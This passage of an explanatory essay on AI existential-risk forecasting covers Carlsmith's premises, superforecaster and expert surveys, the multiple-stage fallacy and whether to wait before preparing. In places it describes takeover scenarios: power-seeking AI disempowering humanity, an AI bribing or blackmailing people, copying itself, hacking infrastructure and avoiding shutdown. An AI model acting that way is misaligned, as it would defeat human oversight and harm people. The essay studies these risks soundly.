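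This is one reason Carlsmith says that his numbers are "for 2070 in particular" and that a later date would raise them. It also means that the 7.9% limit holds only if the probabilities of the other premises stay fixed. If we learned that APS systems would arrive in 2030, the arrival factor would rise to 100%, but the other premises would also have forty years to come true, so some of their probabilities should probably rise too. The increase from 5.1% to 7.9% measures only the effect of becoming certain that the systems will arrive at some point before the deadline.

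### The superforecasters' figures

The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument. Superforecasters are people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events, mostly over periods of a few years or less. They first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and updated their answers in May 2023. The company took the median of their final answers:

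| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct estimate | – | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about arrival, and the product of their probabilities for the first three premises was 42%, twice as high as his. The disagreement comes from the last three premises, where the product is about 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought APS systems would probably arrive by 2070 and people would very probably keep control of them.

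Part of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' concerns values. Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely philosophical, because it depends on how good a future under AI control would be. Without that premise, the superforecasters' figures give a 0.5% chance of disempowerment and his give 5.4%, which is still about a tenfold difference.

He has not moved far towards their estimate. Their written arguments did not persuade him much, and he is unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. Still, he treats the result as some evidence that his own figure is too high.

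The superforecasters also gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. If it did arrive by then, they gave a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with their 1% for catastrophe from APS systems by 2070. The later deadline may account for some of the increase, but the forecasts are for different systems, so we cannot tell how much.

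### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' direct estimate of the overall risk was about five times the product of their separate figures. Multiplying medians may explain some of this difference. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives them 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the last gives 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, even though two of the three forecasters would put the overall chance at 18%.

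Another possible cause is what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A person breaks a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to reach a figure that is much too low. Soares argues roughly that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answers will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided the argument.

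The multiplication is valid, because the chance that two things both happen is always the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The mistake is usually in the later probabilities, because people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true.

A forecaster who doubts the whole argument may still have to estimate the chance of disempowerment assuming its first four premises are true: APS systems have arrived, the incentives to build them are strong, alignment is hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The people who predicted all this would have been right four times, so she should trust them more about the next step than she does today. Soares thinks the later conditional probabilities should often be close to 100%.

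Even people who know about the problem have trouble avoiding it. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and said he had probably not corrected enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer who raised the fallacy, gave six probabilities whose product is about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection. In an appendix, he reduces the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. If the estimate were low because of the number of steps, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. But this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent.

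In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith adds that some claims do consist of many steps. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the small probabilities and expect it not to happen. The skill is in dividing an argument into claims that people can doubt separately. Carlsmith thinks the argument about AI contains at least three claims that reasonable people can doubt for largely different reasons: that AI will arrive by 2070, that alignment is a serious problem, and that people will fail to solve it and die.

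He also sees no strong connection in the world between when AI arrives, how hard alignment is and how well society responds. The best common cause he can find is that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. In that case, learning that one pessimistic premise is true should increase our confidence in the others.

Soares suggests that people should also break the case for survival into separate conditions. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research community takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival, though he says these are not his own numbers. Multiplying the probabilities this way raises the estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

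Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. They might have only 15 years and still succeed if alignment turned out to be very easy. This reply is convincing, but the same caution applies to his own product of probabilities, which leaves out the ways catastrophe could happen without all of his conditions being met.

### Why Carlsmith's product is a lower bound

Carlsmith calls estimates based on his six premises lower bounds because AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 even if one of the premises were false. Somebody might build a misaligned APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Somebody might deploy one by accident even though it did not look attractive to use. A system might also seek power without meeting the definition of an APS system.

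Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for the cases that the product leaves out. Soares thinks the product is much further below the true figure, but Carlsmith doubts that these cases make up as much as half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. Neither the product nor that total includes other kinds of catastrophe, such as one that people cause by misusing AI. Lifland's six probabilities multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%.

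The bound holds only if the six probabilities are right. If Carlsmith has overestimated the chance that misaligned systems would take over, the true risk could be lower than 5%. The superforecasters' figures show how much lower it would be if they are right about the last three premises.

Anyone who accepts his figures must also assign a probability of at least 5% to the conclusion without a date, but the figures alone don't determine how much higher that probability should be.

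### Using forecasts from 2026

Carlsmith chose his arrival figure in 2021, and many forecasters have since made new estimates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert estimate of 80% that AGI, as judged by most of its panel, will exist before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050. These answers suggest a probability of about 40% by 2050, so the figure for 2070 should lie between 40% and 80%. Multiplying that range by Carlsmith's other five factors gives a product between 3.2% and 6.3%.

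Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032. Their probability of arrival by 2070 must therefore be at least 50%, which gives a product between 4.0% and 7.9%.

The two median dates are almost eighteen years apart, but the ranges for 2070 overlap because both dates fall well before the deadline. The disagreement would matter more if the deadline were 2040, because Metaculus users would put the probability of arrival above 50%, while the institute's experts would put it below about 40%.

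None of these figures is a forecast of APS systems. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An APS system could be much narrower, but it must have strategic awareness, and a system might do many jobs well without that. The choice of milestone can matter a lot, since the superforecasters' answers were 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI.

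Someone who believes that APS systems already exist should set the arrival factor to 100%, which gives an overall probability of 7.9% if Carlsmith's other figures stay the same. But that person should also reconsider those figures, because Carlsmith chose them for systems that might arrive at any time up to 2070. Systems that exist in 2026 would have 44 years to cause a catastrophe before his deadline.

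## What forecasters say when the time limit is lifted

Two people who give very different chances of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or only about when the danger will come. One way to find out is to ask them about a much longer period. If their answers are then much closer, their disagreement was largely about dates.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and found many of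 them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

The project lasted eight weeks. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups finished almost as far apart as they started. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

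"Existential catastrophe" was defined narrowly here, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control would not count, although it would be disempowerment in Dung's sense.

### A longer period and a wider set of outcomes

The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, average human wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale, and harm from people misusing AI. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%.

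It is easy to misread this result. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from a careers advice organisation, lists the sceptics' 30% shortly after a figure of 0.38%, which was the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 in the earlier tournament. A reader might conclude that the extra nine centuries turned a tiny risk into a large one. But the outcomes changed as well as the period, and the other forecasts by Rosenberg and colleagues let us separate the two changes:

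| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The first three rows have the same deadline, so the fall in the ratio from 167 to 4.6 comes from counting less extreme outcomes. Extending the period then reduces the ratio to 1.3.

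In percentage points, lengthening the period changes the gap between the groups more than widening the set of outcomes does. The gap is about 20 points for existential catastrophe by 2100 and 27 points for the wider set by 2100, but only 10 points for the wider set over a thousand years. Nearly two-thirds of the 27-point gap was therefore about dates. We cannot assume the same is true of extinction, where the sceptics started from a much lower figure.

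A more recent survey also suggests that the type of harm matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters were the more pessimistic group here, even with a deadline only 24 years away, though the participants were not the same people as in 2023.

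Similar totals can also reflect different fears. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave a median 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing. If the sceptics have similar worries about later centuries, much of their 30% concerns harm that people do to each other with AI, so it is not a 30% chance of disempowerment.

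### When each group expects the harm

The groups also differed in how they spread the wider set of outcomes over the thousand years:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

The concerned group puts almost all of the risk before 2100. The sceptics' estimate of the risk in the twenty-second century is four times as high as the concerned group's. One likely reason is that people who expect very powerful AI within decades also expect its arrival to determine before 2100 whether AI disempowers humanity.

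Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics' probability as more evenly spread, and it is more even than the concerned group's, but the yearly risk is not constant like the one in the earlier example. It is about 0.10 percentage points a year until 2100, 0.12 in the following century and 0.02 after that. These figures fit a dangerous period that begins later and lasts longer than the concerned group expects, rather than a danger that simply accumulates for as long as AI exists.

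A sceptic with the alias James said his view of existential risk from AI "would be substantially different" for the twenty-second, twenty-third or twenty-fourth century. He expected that superintelligence would take longer to build than others thought, then some time to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone. Another sceptic, Blake, thought people could probably build AI able to create extinction-level technology at some point, but probably not in the next 77 years. Both could accept much of an argument for AI risk that sets no date, while rejecting the same argument with a deadline of 2100.

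### Powerful AI and the displacement of humans

The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics put it at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and would count it as achieved once over 60% of a panel of economists agreed that it had been.

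The participants also said when, if ever, they expected AI to displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count as displacing them, AI would have to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

Since the sceptics thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, their median dates for the two events are at least 350 years apart. They gave several reasons for such a long delay:

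- Even if AI can do 95% of cognitive tasks, the rest may include many important ones. Self-driving cars handled most driving long before they could handle all of it.
- Physical skills may take machines much longer to learn than reasoning, and an AI would need them to control resources in the physical world.
- Developers may run out of useful training data.
- People may decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

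The concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or act through computer systems. They also expected human-level AI to speed up research on better AI, which would shorten the time between AI that is good at most jobs and AI that is better than humans at everything.

This disagreement shows an ambiguity in the evidence for Dung's first premise, that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it. The premise depends both on when people can build AI that outperforms them at most intellectual work and on when they can build AI that would win a conflict with humanity. Forecasts of AI progress and computing power mostly concern the first date. A gap of twenty years between the two dates would hardly matter to the argument, but if the gap were 350 years, the premise would be false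 even if nearly everyone was right about the first date.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, which gives the two events separate premises, answered much as the sceptics did here.

The year 2450 is not exactly a forecast of Dung's second date, however, because participants estimated when AI *will* have displaced humans, not when it first *could*. A shortage of capable robots would be a reason to doubt Dung's first premise, but a decision not to deploy powerful AI would not, because that premise concerns only what humanity can build. Some sceptics also expected AI systems to share human values, which is an objection to his third premise.

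Displacement is not always a catastrophe either, and some participants said they would not necessarily regard it as bad. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether displacement would include people who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, people who gradually turn themselves into AIs, or people who carefully choose AI successors. Participants could reasonably have counted all three as displacement, even though AI would not have taken control against anyone's wishes in any of them.

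A typical sceptic gives AI about an even chance of displacing humans by 2450, yet the median sceptic gives only a 30% chance of any of the bad outcomes by 3023. Someone who holds both views must see at least a 20% chance that AI displaces humans without causing any of those outcomes. Such a future might be pleasant, but it could still be disempowerment if humans had lost all say over it.

### Disagreements that a date would not settle

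More agreement about timing would still leave the two groups divided over what goals an advanced AI would develop. The concerned participants thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would be very likely to develop dangerous goals. The sceptics agreed that it might, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals much more likely than others. One sceptic, Gus, put the chance that a superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought other sceptics would consider even that high.

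The two groups also disagreed about "transformative" economic growth, meaning growth in world GDP of more than 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned group gave it a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. But learning that such growth would happen would not have brought their views closer. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make an existential catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

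Evidence from the next few years was not expected to narrow the disagreement much either. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the median pair of opponents' 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

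All of this comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so we cannot infer from their medians how common either view is. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over centuries, either. The study is better evidence about how an informed disagreement can be structured than about the size of the risk.

### What the sceptics said about policy

Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worrying. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote Gus. Another sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The groups' median forecasts for AI killing that many people by 2100 were close to those figures, at 1% and 32%.

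The remark is right about only some measures. The earlier table of invented costs was based on a catastrophe that kills everyone. If it kills 60% of people, the chance needed to justify each measure rises to about 0.2% for safety research, 0.4% for regulation and 2.1% for a worldwide halt. A 1% risk would then justify the research and the regulation but not the halt, while a 25% risk would justify all three.

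Two people whose expected dates for displacement are four centuries apart could therefore support the same research programme and the same regulation. The sceptic, who expects the later date, can still give a small probability to disaster this century, and that is enough to justify the less drastic measures. Their disagreement about timing matters when somebody proposes a measure as drastic as a halt. These were comments by individual participants, though, and other sceptics might disagree about which measures are justified.

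### Asking AI researchers with and without a time limit

AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, has tested the effect of a time limit with a much larger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The organisers randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

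The version without a time limit had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. About a quarter of respondents, or roughly 700 people, got a version with a 100-year limit, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives their median, also 5%, but calls it a mean. The third version also had no time limit, but it asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

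AI Impacts published the next edition of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the version of the question without a time limit. The mean of the 1,489 answers to all three versions was 18.2%.

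If about half of these people again got the version without a limit, the other two versions must have averaged about 18.1% between them. The hundred-year limit could still have made a difference. If the loss-of-control question averaged 20%, for example, the hundred-year question would have averaged about 16%.

We would expect researchers who think like the concerned group, which put 35 of its 40 percentage points before 2100, to give only slightly different answers to the two wordings. Researchers who think like the sceptics should give a much lower answer when the question has a time limit. The arrival forecasts in the 2024 survey fit either possibility. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, which would leave most of the hundred years for something to go wrong. But when the question was about automating every occupation,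 they gave a 50% chance by 2098, which would leave only about 26 years.

Less interesting explanations are also possible. People who see no time limit may assume one, and a century is a natural choice. Others may write 5% to mean "unlikely but possible" whatever the period. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median can also stay at 5% while many individual answers change. Even a difference in means could be due to chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the means of two random groups of 1,321 and 700 people could differ by nearly two points even if the wording had no effect.

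The third version covers only extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, which cannot be more likely than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way. Yet its median in 2023 was twice that of the general question. The narrower wording apparently raised the answers when it should have lowered them or left them the same, so a change of a point or two after adding a time limit would be hard to interpret.

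Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective. If he is right, the answers to every version of the question may be too high. Comparisons between versions are less affected, because the organisers assigned the versions at random.

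Even a perfectly measured difference of zero would show only that researchers put little of the risk more than a century away. Someone deciding how urgently to act would also need to know whether researchers expect the danger in ten years or in ninety. To find out, AI Impacts could ask each researcher about several periods side by side, as Rosenberg and colleagues did. People who see "by 2050", "by 2100" and "ever" on the same page are much less likely to overlook the time limit, and their answers would show how much of the risk each expects to come later.

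## Whether a late arrival date would justify waiting

A late arrival date for dangerous AI justifies waiting to work on preventing a catastrophe only if the date is further away than the *lead time*, meaning how long the preparation takes. If AI arrives in 2100 and preparation takes ten years, people can wait until 2090. If preparation takes 70 years, they have to start by 2030.

### Aliens and Mars

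In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared advanced AI to an alien civilisation in an article for The Independent. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". According to Time, the aliens in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* give 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an automatic out-of-office message.

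Waiting looks foolish in this story because preparing for a superior civilisation could easily take decades. The story also assumes that the aliens will certainly come and that people can do something useful before they arrive. Waiting would be less foolish if the aliens had given 5,000 years' notice. But if they had given no date, people would have to allow for their arriving as early as next week.

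Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made a comparison that supports waiting. In a 2015 interview, reproduced as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on them productively now. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people had not even landed on Mars yet.

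Only one of Ng's two reasons for waiting is about the date. The other is that nobody can do anything useful until AI is far more advanced, which would make early work a waste even if dangerous AI were ten years away. Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars also assumes that preparation would take little time and that there would be plenty of warning. Settlers on Mars would notice the crowding long before it killed anyone, and they could build more housing or stop new arrivals. AI might not become dangerous so slowly or so visibly.

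Ng did not oppose all early work. Fortune (2016) reports that he told an audience that year he had no objection to committees studying the danger, but did not want to sit on one.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed experts, most of whom expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, and he called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether we should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts think they are more than 25 years away. A danger 25 years away is already urgent if preparing for it takes 30 years.

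### The cost of waiting ten years

Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so any estimate of the risk of waiting has to use probabilities. Suppose preparation takes 20 years, and dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 25% chance of arriving within 30.

| Work starts | Preparation is complete | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | in 20 years | 10% |
| In ten years | in 30 years | 25% |

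Waiting adds 15 percentage points to the chance that people will not be ready. To get the added chance of catastrophe, we multiply this by the part of the conditional risk that preparation would remove. If the conditional risk is 8% and complete preparation would remove all of it, waiting adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, or 96 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If preparation would remove only a tenth of the risk, waiting adds 0.12 points.

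Waiting is risky even though AI will probably take more than 30 years to arrive. Suppose the median arrival date is 50 years away and preparation takes 20 years. If people waited 30 years to start preparing, there would be a 50% chance that AI arrived before they finished.

The example assumes that unfinished preparation is worthless. If each year of work provides a twentieth of the benefit, people who start in ten years will have three-quarters of it when AI arrives in year 25. But waiting would then also reduce the benefit if AI arrives within 20 years, because people who started at once would have done more by that time. If the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the first 20 years, and separately over the next ten, counting partial preparation reduces the loss from waiting from 15 points to the equivalent of 7.5.

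The same kind of calculation can favour a slow project. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether he has time to write another book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if misaligned) within five years at 1 in 5. The chance of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. Ord had previously assumed he did not have enough time.

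### Why later work may be better

Twelve years earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* set out the main reason to wait, which he calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then discover that another risk was more important, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

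Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. In a survey at the time, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, while leading AI researchers said 2050.

An advantage of that size could easily outweigh the added risk of not being ready in time. In the example above, preparation that starts now is ready in time in 90% of cases, and preparation that starts in ten years is ready in 75%. If the conditional risk is the same whenever AI arrives, waiting prevents more harm as long as the later work is more than 1.2 times as effective as work that starts now (90/75). A tenfold advantage would justify waiting even if it cut the chance of being ready from 90% to 10%.

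This comparison suits a person who has a fixed amount of labour and must choose when to use it. A government can pay some researchers now and more later. The tenfold figure was also a guess, made before researchers had large language models to study. Someone who expects dangerous AI to resemble today's systems has less reason to think current research will be irrelevant.

Ord did not recommend doing nothing in the meantime. He favoured four kinds of early work:

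- *Course setting*: finding out which risks and approaches deserve attention, before people spend years on the wrong ones.
- *Self-improvement*: gaining skills, political influence or a better-run organisation, which people can then use for longer.
- *Growth*: raising money and recruiting others. An hour spent building a movement early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Research with many successive steps*: nobody can build the second floor of a skyscraper before the first, and extra workers do not remove that constraint.

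Ord was least sure about the last of these, because the business examples he knew of needed a couple of years at most. Growth and self-improvement largely avoid the problem of nearsightedness, because money and influence remain useful if AI turns out not to be the main danger. He also allowed for some early specialist research to find out whether a risk is credible and to persuade academics to take it seriously. In his view, a late date mainly changes what people should do now.

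### Preparing for early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for doing direct safety research early. He points out that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many others will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives late.

Extra safety work brings diminishing returns. On one model, the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If AI that arrives late will have received ten times as much safety work as AI that arrives early, an extra year of work on the early case is worth ten times as much as one on the late case, other things being equal.

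Cotton-Barratt defines "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median estimates of a few colleagues:

- arrival soon is 0.22 times as likely as arrival later;
- work done today is 1.5 times as relevant to AI that arrives soon;
- AI that arrives later will have received 10 times as much safety work.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, even though the early case is much less likely. His second model assumes that work done today attracts more work in future, which benefits the later case. This model multiplies the 0.22 by only 3, because his colleagues' median estimate was that the later case had already received three times as much work. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as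 valuable.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models. His colleagues' estimates differed so much that the first model gives about 0.12 using all the lowest ones and about 150 using all the highest. These models cannot settle how to divide the work, but they show that a low probability of early arrival does not by itself justify ignoring that possibility.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system, October 2032, falls within Cotton-Barratt's first 20 years, so someone who accepts that forecast should think early arrival is at least as likely as later arrival. If his other estimates still held, both models would then favour the early case, by factors of at least 15 and 3.

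Cotton-Barratt also noted a reason people might neglect the early case. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for that will probably look foolish afterwards. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he recommended a balanced mix of projects because AI could also arrive late.

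### Waiting for warning signs

Instead of relying on a date, people could wait for signs that the danger is getting closer. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several distinct developments, or checkpoints.
2. These include people building such AI, giving up control over the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being unable to shut it down.
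3. Each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to intervene.

Conclusion: people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these points.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a fuller version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. An AI that killed everyone would lose these unless machines already ran the mines, ships, factories and power stations. They expect full automation to take a long time, partly because robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and conclude that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming more credible. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they oppose making it a global priority.

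The argument for waiting until signs of danger appear would apply whether superintelligence arrived in 2035 or 2300, but it works only if the signs appear early enough to prepare. If preparation takes 20 years and the first convincing sign comes five years before the danger, people who wait for it will finish 15 years too late. If they had already done the slowest parts, which take 15 years, five years' warning would be enough. The argument is therefore a better reason to delay the final steps than to delay all preparation.

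Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could intervene once superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into infrastructure and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find it more promising to intervene before anyone builds it, but that would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it.

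People who wait for a warning might not get one, or might not act on it. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and developers understand little about how the models work. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down a warning. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined it.

That was a single request for a voluntary pause, made when no one could point to a catastrophe caused by AI. Companies might respond differently after a serious accident. But people who plan to wait for one are relying on it to come early enough to leave time to prepare and to be small enough to survive. The argument's conclusion is also only that people *can* prevent the threat, not that they will.

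In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that people are unlikely to know when AI will transform the world until it is about to happen, by which point only the bluntest responses will be possible. He compares officials who take uncertainty as a reason to wait with a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

An agreed threshold might make a warning harder to ignore, because each step in AI progress might otherwise seem too small to justify a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest using the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. But that point would mark the start of very rapid progress, so any preparation that takes decades would have to begin earlier.

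### Leaving the work to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more optimistic reason to wait, that future AI could do the work for us. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which they call an *intelligence explosion*. It would bring new weapons, new ways to seize power and many other problems. A sceptic might say that alignment is the only problem people need to prepare for, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems wouldn't matter, while an aligned one could solve them.

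MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching by hand for new drugs has limited value. Most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can probably wait too, because they expect the technology to come late in the intelligence explosion.

People cannot leave alignment for an aligned superintelligence to solve, because they need to solve it before they can trust such a system. Other problems may also become serious before a superintelligence can help. For example, a politician or company head could use less advanced AI to seize power and then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have helped to remove them.

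Some solutions also take years, however capable the AI is. Governments have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn enough to judge the advice they receive, and voters may have to wait for the next election to replace a reckless leader.

Some opportunities may disappear if governments wait. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. A government might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Once one side has won, it no longer risks getting nothing, so it loses this reason to share.

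Whether these points call for action now still depends partly on the date. If superintelligence were certain to arrive only in 2150, diplomats could take ten years over a treaty and start in 2130. Precedents are a better reason to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If the new agreements last as long, they will still apply in the late 2080s. For a problem like this, the time to start depends on when the opportunity closes, which may be long before dangerous AI arrives.

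### Whether later arrival is safer

A later arrival date for superintelligence would give people more time to prepare but leave them exposed to other dangers for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese compares the two effects using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

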